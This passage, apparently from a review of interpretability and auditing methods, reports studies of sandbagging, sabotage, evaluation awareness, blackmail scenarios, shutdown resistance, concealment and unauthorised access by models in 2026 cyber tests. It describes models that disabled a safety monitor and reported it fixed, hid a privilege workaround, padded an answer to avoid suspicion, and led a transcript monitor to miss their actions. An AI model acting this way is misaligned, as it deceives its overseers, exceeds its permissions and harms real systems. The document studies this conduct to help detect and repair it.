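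The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers. Some features in the underperforming models looked suspicious, such as one for acknowledging that information might be wrong. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original, honest model concerned refusing unethical requests, and an investigator could easily have mistaken that feature for a sign of sandbagging.

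Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples before measuring what they can do. This removes underperformance without anyone needing to detect or understand it, so studying the model's internals adds nothing for this purpose. The method may be less reliable on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, since it could perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere. The method also needs correct examples, which are hard to produce for open-ended work like research.

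### Faults that behaviour reveals

Auditors can find some serious faults without access to a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. When one version had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

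An automated agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were harmless then had two hours to classify all five, and got every one right. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, the agent had usually flagged the right transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged scores over thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

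This is encouraging about sabotage by models that were not trained to hide it. One of the saboteurs wrote openly in its reasoning about a secret goal. Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that conceal their sabotage or recognise that they are in an audit. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that develop on their own. Auditors did not foresee the cyberattacks that AI systems carried out in 2026.

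### Words a model is ready to say

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a white-box method meant to reveal what a model is considering but has not written. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers found a limited set of patterns with a similar function in language models, which they call the J-space. A model can report these patterns, hold them in mind and reason with them.

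Their tool is the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final activations, at the same point in the text and at every later one. They then averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(activations at this layer)

The symbol ∂ means a small change, so J measures how much each final activation changes for each small change at the earlier layer. Multiplying a set of activations by J, then scoring the result as the model does when it chooses its next word, gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. J is averaged over many prompts to separate a general tendency to mention something from what one particular text calls for.

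When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" at the moment of decision and "fake" as the model wrote about adding the bug. Neither idea had yet appeared in the model's text.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the model was only asked to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a comparable model without the planted objective. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. An investigator who didn't would have seen them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

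In another model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, words like "secretly" and "trick" appeared when it was given ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after training on documents about cheating, before the model had received any reward for cheating. They may therefore partly reflect what the model had learned about, as well as what it intended to do.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

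A model that passes an audit may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. This evaluation awareness has made some results hard to interpret. After the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Fortune (2025) reported a warning that the model's test results were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

The simplest measure of test awareness is how often a model's answers or reasoning mention that it is being tested. This misses awareness that the model does not mention, so Anthropic's researchers also look for signs of it in the activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, they first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then used a verbaliser to describe the activations in words at the start of each of the model's turns, and another model judged whether each description referred to a test.

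Anthropic reports that 7.6 per cent of the remaining turns showed awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In one example, the model refused to help someone buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning treated the danger of nuclear proliferation as real, but the verbaliser described the exchange as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". In real coding sessions within the company, roughly 0.3 per cent of turns (7 of about 2,700) showed awareness.

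The figure of 7.6 per cent could understate how often awareness might matter. Nearly 29 per cent of conversations contained at least one turn with unstated awareness, and one such turn could affect everything that followed. However, the researchers saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the scenarios that evoked the most awareness and the rest.

They also built a probe from matched prompts that differed in whether they described a situation as a test. Its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Either the two instruments measure different things or at least one measures awareness poorly, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

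Nobody can check these measurements against what a model really "believes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the verbaliser's results moved in the expected direction on Claude Opus 4.6:

- Tests produced more signs of awareness than ordinary use. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested.
- Steering the model towards or away from awareness raised or lowered the measured rate.
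- Rewriting test questions to look like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 tests they tried.

These checks support using the verbaliser to compare tests, but they do not show that a measured rate of 20 per cent means the model is aware 20 per cent of the time. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the verbaliser detected less awareness than appeared openly in the model's responses, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

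The Jacobian lens gives partly independent support. Its score for words like "fictional" was higher in turns that the verbaliser flagged, with an AUROC of 85 per cent. However, both methods use the same activations and could share some errors.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that a deceptive model might lie, and that the question might lead a model to notice clues it had missed. Both objections are reasonable, but a direct comparison of the two methods would still be useful because asking takes almost no effort.

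### Suppressing the recognition

If researchers can find the directions that represent a model's awareness that it is being tested, they can remove them and run the test again. Anthropic had already done something similar by steering Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 global-workspace study applied the idea to the same model, using the Jacobian lens and a single scenario. In the scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

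Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments that seemed to show that the model recognized a test, and removed the directions for these from the activations throughout the text. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
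|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said it was being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the global-workspace study concludes that this recognition was one cause, and that removing it exposed a tendency the ordinary test had hidden.

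Anthropic ran a wider range of tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. The researchers suppressed directions for being tested, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour rose moderately, with the largest increase in cooperating with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression.

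### What a corrected estimate is worth

If Anthropic had only the unaltered runs of the blackmail test, standard statistics would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of blackmail in this scenario was below about 1.7 per cent. The altered runs suggest a rate of around 7 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 12. If suppression removed only the model's awareness of being tested, the higher figure is the better guide to how the model would act if it believed the same situation was real. The coding sessions suggest that models rarely suspect a test in ordinary use, although suspicion may be more common when the stakes are high.

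This large correction to the safety estimate leaves the model itself unchanged, so it protects nobody until the company responds, for example by training the model further, adding a monitor or restricting what the model can do with email. Neither figure measures the rate of blackmail in real use, because few users present a model with both a secret and a threat to shut it down.

The case for using internals this way is stronger than in the auditing games, where black-box tools often did the same work better. Here, reading a model's outputs cannot reveal awareness of being tested that the model never mentions, and telling a model to believe that a test is real may only make it more suspicious.

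### Whether suppression distorts behaviour

The main objection is that altering a model's activations may create misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Something similar happened in AuditBench, where steering towards honesty led models to report faults they did not have.

The blackmail experiment removed the directions for 28 words, including "fake", which the lens also showed when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug. Removing that direction might weaken a model's ability to recognize its own dishonesty as well as its ability to recognize a test. The researchers also compared the altered model's rate of blackmail only with the unaltered model's, and did not report results for removing 28 unrelated words.

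In about 52 of the 180 unaltered runs, the model did not mention a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of those 52. If it was unaware of the test in those runs, and suppression only removes awareness, it should have attempted blackmail roughly four times. Assuming the same rate in every version of the scenario, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only about 2 per cent. So either the model often recognised the test without mentioning it, or suppression changed something besides awareness. The verbaliser's results make the first explanation quite plausible, but they don't rule out the second.

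The Mythos Preview experiments controlled for this problem better. The researchers also steered with directions for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, and these had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. They kept the steering weak enough that strange outputs remained very rare. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. A more specific side effect is still possible, because the directions for being tested or monitored might also carry some of the model's caution about harmful requests.

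Suppression does not always produce misbehaviour. Some directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. A test that still finds no misbehaviour after suppression is therefore only weakly reassuring, because the model may still recognise the test without mentioning it.

Developers can also make a test more realistic without editing the model's activations. In the global-workspace study, realistic rewriting lowered the lens's measure of awareness on all 11 sets of questions, significantly on 8. Rewriting does not eliminate awareness, however, and may be difficult for elaborate scenarios. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount when a company rewrote the scenario and when it suppressed awareness, distortion would be a much less likely explanation.

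## Finding the cause of a fault already seen

People investigating an incident start with a transcript in which the model did something wrong, whereas an auditor may not know whether a model has a fault. Investigators can often point to the step where the model went wrong. They want to know why it happened so they can repair the model, or at least predict when it will happen again. If understanding how models work makes them easier to debug, the benefit should be clearest in these investigations.

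### The steps of an investigation

A full investigation has six steps, though few investigators take all of them:

1. Reproduce the behaviour by running the model many times from just before the fault, and record how often it recurs.
2. Rerun the model from chosen points with altered evidence, such as a reworded instruction or an added fact.
3. Read the model's internals at the points where its behaviour changes.
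4. Form a hypothesis that predicts something rival explanations do not.
5. Test the hypothesis by intervening on the supposed cause.
6. Search the training data for whatever taught the model to act this way.

Suppose the clinic's model again gives a child an adult dose, this time near the end of a long conversation. Its developer reruns the last answer 100 times and gets an adult dose 60 times, but only 5 times when the question restates the child's age. Probing the activations for the age and then changing it there would help show whether the model no longer represented the age or represented it but failed to use it. The developer could then search the training data for long conversations where the expected reply ignored early details.

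Rerunning a model with altered evidence takes few resources and doesn't require access to the model's internals or depend on its account of why it acted. The main weakness is that a rerun usually starts partway through a transcript, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing what it has already done.

### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained only to write insecure code sometimes produced fantasies of world domination when asked about unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which OpenAI first released in 2025, Wang et al. (2026) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models.

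*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes using a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after harmful training. The researchers first picked out the features whose activity differed most between the two versions of the model. They then steered the model with these features and sampled many answers to see which features affected the misbehaviour.

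The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, a follow-up on models with public weights, describes a small group of such features for traits like toxicity and sarcasm. These findings suggest that the fault spreads because training on insecure code also makes the model act like a character who would write such code on purpose, and that character gives bad answers to other questions too.

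Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples then restored its good behaviour. A developer who had noticed the misbehaviour could have tried this without knowing about the persona feature and might have finished just as soon, so it is unclear whether the discovery would have shortened the repair. The discovery did provide an explanation of why such different kinds of bad data produce a similar result, and a possible warning sign for developers who haven't yet noticed any misbehaviour.

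Reading the reasoning that some models write out takes less work, and it gave part of the same explanation. Some of the misaligned models referred in their reasoning to playing a "bad boy persona". OpenAI says in its account of the work that reading this reasoning was useful, but that it may not remain useful and that some models don't write any. GPT-4o is one of them, so the researchers had good reason to look at activations.

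The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers had caused the fault themselves and could compare two models that differed only in one known set of training examples. Developers train a commercial model on many kinds of task at once, and a fault may have no single source.

### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One explanation was that the models had acquired something like a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated and settled on a simpler explanation without using interpretability tools.

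Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's version of the experiment, in which a model requests maths problems one at a time. When it receives the third, a message warns that its next request will shut it down. The model can submit its answers only after receiving all the problems, so accepting the shutdown means failing the task.

The researchers first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. Whenever the model had been told to allow shutdown and did not comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the resistance came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. If so, either clarifying the priority or removing the conflict should end the resistance. If the model had a drive to survive, some resistance should remain, especially if it expected to be destroyed. The table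 gives the results of 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

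A model that looked around the file system before obeying counted as resisting, so the 7 per cent compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. With the clearer instructions, Gemini resisted in none of 1,000 runs, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of resistance was below about 0.3 per cent. The same instructions also removed the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

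The repair was a few extra sentences in the prompt, and the team did not claim that it would work elsewhere. Palisade had tried its own clarifications with less success. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that in one test, stricter wording increased resistance by the model Grok 4 from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also finds that the wording and placement of the instruction matter. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. DeepMind's team had tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own. The team took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording, which makes the experiment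 too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival.

One commenter on the post thought the team had missed the point, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal and a capable model may therefore conclude on its own that it should avoid shutdown. The model's compliance when told that shutdown takes priority shows that instructions outweigh this reasoning, but the reasoning may still be there, and developers can't write a special instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment was no longer evidence of that tendency. Both points seem right. The diagnosis is evidence against a survival drive as the explanation for these runs, but a model that gets its priorities wrong could still do a lot of damage.

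Later results are mixed. Fortune (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared once language stressing the importance of the model's goal was removed from prompts. Such language is very rare in the prompts businesses use. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models protecting other models from shutdown even though its prompts contained no such language.

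Starting with the model's internals would probably not have been better. Because the prompt was about being shut down, a feature for self-preservation might well have been active, and the researchers could have mistaken it for the cause. Changing the instructions tested the hypothesis directly and took very little effort.

### Signs of concealment

Some questions are harder to settle by changing the prompt, such as whether a model that broke a rule recognised the rule at the time, or whether a harmless-looking step afterwards was an attempt to hide what it had done. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases that raise such questions, both from early versions of the model.

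In one case, the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a workaround that gave it more access than it was supposed to have, and designed the workaround to delete itself after use. In a code comment, it gave a plausible reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. But as it ran the deletion, features related to strategic manipulation became active, and the activation verbaliser's output for this step was "cleanup to avoid detection".

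In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the figure without disclosing where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error so the answer would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the search was an honest mistake. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only once the answer appeared.

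The internals helped most with the comment in the first case and the search in the second, because both had an innocent explanation that the text alone could not confirm or rule out. But the text did contain evidence of wrongdoing. The model called its own workaround "sneaky" and wrote that its margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A person or text monitor reading either transcript would have had good reason to investigate.

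The evidence about the model's motives is also fairly weak. A verbaliser can invent details, and a feature for manipulation might become active because deleting one's own code resembles what malicious programs do, whatever the model's reason for doing it. The absence of worrying features is even weaker evidence, since the autoencoder covered one layer and may have no feature for what the researchers were looking for. The case for deliberate concealment would be much stronger if suppressing the manipulation features led the model to leave the workaround in place but did not affect its ordinary tidying of files.

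### From the fault back to its training

Anthropic's researchers also tried to find out how training had produced this sort of misbehaviour. They collected transcripts in which the trained model misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the final model and the pretrained model continue it. The pretrained model had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

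The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model was continuing transcripts that might already have contained hints of misbehaviour. But it suggests that further training made some faults worse and that others were already present in the pretrained model.

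The researchers then looked for features that would explain the changes, and had little success. The effect of a given feature often changed during training, so they could not explain much by saying that training had strengthened features that cause misbehaviour or weakened features that prevent it. The features with the largest effects on behaviour also did not clearly tend to be the ones whose activity had changed most.

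The researchers also tried a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases or commands from an episode of misbehaviour. This sometimes led them to training examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Anthropic concluded that particular training examples explained at least some of the faults better than a general change in the model's internal mechanisms did.

This differs from OpenAI's result, where comparing features before and after training worked well. One likely reason is that the models OpenAI compared differed only by training on one narrow set of examples, whereas Anthropic's differed by long and varied training. If so, feature comparisons may be most useful when developers save many versions of a model during training and compare consecutive ones.

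Text search finds only examples that share wording with the fault, so it would not have explained why insecure code leads to talk of world domination. It also requires access to the training data. But when it works, it shows the developer which examples to remove or correct. Anthropic believes that the final version of Mythos Preview takes overly aggressive actions much less often than the early versions did, and it never observed this sort of concealment in the final version. Anthropic's findings about features do not explain the improvement.

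### What a model believed during real incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each test the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that everything they reached was part of a simulation.

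Anthropic revised this view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident. By then, investigators had studied the first three in depth by reading the models' reasoning, interrupting the transcripts to ask questions, rerunning them with edited evidence, and examining activations. The company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

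The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators tested whether the model could recognise signs of a real system by showing separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described what it saw as real in only 1 per cent of its steps. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so once it had committed to a plan, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

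This does not settle whether the model's internal state matched its claim that the environment was simulated. To check, the investigators used a verbaliser and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely a set of activations resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences calling the environment simulated, the template lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The verbaliser's output gave some indication that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 steps (19 per cent) where the model had explicitly called it simulated.

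Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. Even that reading may be too strong, because the model was processing output from real systems, and the verbaliser may have been describing that output rather than what the model believed about it. Running the verbaliser on simulated sessions would show how often it mistakenly reports a real environment.

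The model called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers to the investigators' questions. The verbaliser also described 103 of these answers as attempts to justify continuing. But the model was writing arguments that it was in a simulation, so the description may only summarise the text.

Anthropic's investigators put the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The investigation had just shown that the model's statements were unreliable, but the investigators could still learn from them by varying the circumstances and seeing how the answers changed. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers and 27 per cent of those it was told would remain private.

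### Similar faults with different causes

The most useful evidence came from the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 had also taken harmful actions against a real company's system, and its transcript looks rather like Mythos 5's. But the two models responded differently when investigators edited the evidence shown to them. The table gives the share of reruns in which each model went on to act against its target.

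| Model | What the investigators added | Model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the system was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

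Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the system was real, so further signs of this made no difference. It seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it mostly stopped when it learned that it did not. In most of the remaining 23 per cent of reruns, it only read information. When Mythos 5 was given signs that the system was real, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it carried on just as often. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22 per cent of reruns.

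These differences call for different repairs. A developer could reduce the fault in Opus 4.7 by stating clearly what the model may access, or by training it to check. Mythos 5 needs training that changes how it acts under uncertainty, because better evidence was not enough. This supports the premise that knowing the cause of a fault narrows the choice of repairs. The investigators found the causes by intervening on the text, which fits Woodward's account, but they learned little about the mechanism inside either model.

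Reruns also showed that a single transcript can give too favourable an impression of a model's judgement. In another incident, an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped, but when investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If every ten steps brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more steps to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

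### A remedy without a root cause

Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests training was not generally rewarding them. The company found no single root cause.

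Comparing versions of the model was more informative. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained one version on some deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, because staff found that version more usable and the safety tests of the time showed only a small difference. After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a checkpoint partway through the original run, using a wider set of impossible tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the model trained with the additional tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

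As with aspirin, researchers have evidence that the remedy works, because they changed the training and compared the results, but they don't know why the fault arose or which internal mechanism the training changed. They measured biased reasoning in simulated tests graded by another model, so it is also uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to real use.

The quickest protection did not require diagnosing the model. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, nine days before the assessment. By then the company had introduced monitors that limit harm, whatever its cause, by stopping a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

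The diagnosis did improve one kind of protection. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning made the monitor useless for the internal research model, because the evidence against that model appeared only in its reasoning. Developers would therefore want to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning. This finding may prevent harm, and it came from reading and editing transcripts.

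### Outside investigations

Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models were at fault. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the four incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it released a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August report and relied only on that report.

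A separate incident allows a better check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running cybersecurity tests with internet access deliberately switched on when some models took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI found such actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Of the 19 actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI improved its security and monitoring, and investigated why the models had behaved this way (AISI, 2026).

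Its researchers built simulated copies of the test, observed what models did in them and asked the models what they were allowed to do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

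These findings closely match Anthropic's account of its own incidents. An outside group reached them from the models' behaviour, reasoning and answers, which can be studied without access to activations. This is fairly strong evidence that the diagnosis did not require reading the models' internals, although better tools for reading them might still have revealed something about the model's beliefs.

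It is less clear whether the fault has been repaired. In Anthropic's simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise they are being evaluated.

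Behaviour in a simulation can't easily settle this, so examining the models' internals could help. Investigators could suppress the newer models' recognition of the test, as Anthropic did in the blackmail experiment, and run the scenario again. This might make the models more dangerous or less. In the blackmail experiment, recognising a test made the model behave better, but in these scenarios the newer models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that their surroundings were simulated.

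## Changing behaviour by steering and editing a model's internals

Once investigators think they know which part of a model causes a fault, they can try to change that part directly. Editing changes the model's weights, while steering leaves them alone. Barez and colleagues open their survey with the hope that studying a model's mechanisms can yield "more reliable control over it". If understanding gives control, someone who knows what a feature represents, or where a model stores a fact, should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

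### How steering works

The basic operation is a single addition, made at one layer or several:

steered activations = original activations + strength × direction

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, find the direction by averaging the differences between pairs of contrasting examples, a method often used to build probes. The two examples in each pair contain the same question, but only one has an answer that shows the behaviour. Steering with a positive strength should then produce more of the behaviour, and steering with a negative strength should produce less.

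In the earlier three-activation network, the direction for anger was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for urgency was (0, 0.6, 0.8). The table shows the effect of steering the calm French message towards anger.

| Strength | Activations | Anger score | Urgency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −3, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | (5.2, −1.4, 1) | 2 | −0.04 |
| 5 | (7, 1, 1) | 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | (10, 5, 1) | 10 | 3.8 |

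Urgency rises too, by 0.48 for each unit of strength. At strength 10 the anger score is twice that of any of the original messages, so the later layers receive numbers unlike those they learned to process. This is probably one reason strong steering tends to make a model's text repetitive or incoherent.

The scores rise in a straight line, but the model's behaviour may not, because every later layer processes the altered activations further.

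### Averages that hide failures

Tan and colleagues tested steering on two chat models of the time, using 40 sets of questions, most of which covered one trait each. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model's preference for the answer matching the target behaviour changed. The effect varied widely between questions in every set. In several sets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half the questions.

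Steering can improve the average answer even when it makes many answers worse. If it moves 60 per cent of answers 3 points in the right direction and 40 per cent 2 points in the wrong one, the average gain is 1 point. A clinic that steered its model towards caution and looked only at the average would not know that many patients were getting less cautious answers.

Some of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the trait. For some traits, steering worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the direction. Directions often kept working when the prompt changed, but they worked best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because developers mostly want steering for behaviour that a model does not already show.

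Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions to investigate why steering is unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated the two kinds of answer well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Developers can check for this before steering a model, which is a modest benefit of studying its internals.

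### Editing a stored fact

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, but an edit to the weights lasts. Editing is therefore suited to correcting a fact that the model has wrong or out of date, such as the maximum dose of a drug.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied an editing method called ROME in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices as a memory that links subjects to information about them. In simplified form, it changes the matrix so that

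new output = old output + u × (k · x)

Here x is the matrix's input, k is a pattern that stands for the subject of the fact, and u is the change that produces the new answer. The product k · x measures how well the input matches the pattern. The layer adds all of u when the product is 1 and none of it when the product is 0, so an edit is rather like steering that applies only when a particular subject comes up.

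After a successful edit, a model gives the new answer even when someone rewords the question, and its answers about similar subjects stay the same. After an edit about Paris, for example, it should answer questions about Marseille as it did before.

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit with the help of causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact. In one example, a model completing a sentence about the location of the Space Needle gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers added random noise to its representation of the name, the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability recovered:

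tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) ÷ (original probability − noised probability)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the information.

In a test on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not help in choosing where to edit a fact, although the place with the largest tracing effect seems the obvious choice. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

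The increase was bound to be small, because ROME succeeded at nearly every layer and so left little variation to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, in which the researchers left the noise in the input and edited the model to give the right answer anyway.

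They suggest this happens because a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, so a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows where the information is, which may not be where a change would be most effective.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers short English sentences and models that are small by current standards. Tracing was still useful, because it helped to show that the last part of a subject's name matters most, and ROME works better there. But the experiment is a clear case in which better knowledge of a mechanism did not improve control over it.

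### Steering against simply asking

By 2025 researchers had invented many ways to steer models, but few had compared them properly with giving the model an instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did so for 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was

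3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

and was zero if any of the three scores was zero. An answer that was full of bridges but ignored the request therefore earned nothing.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
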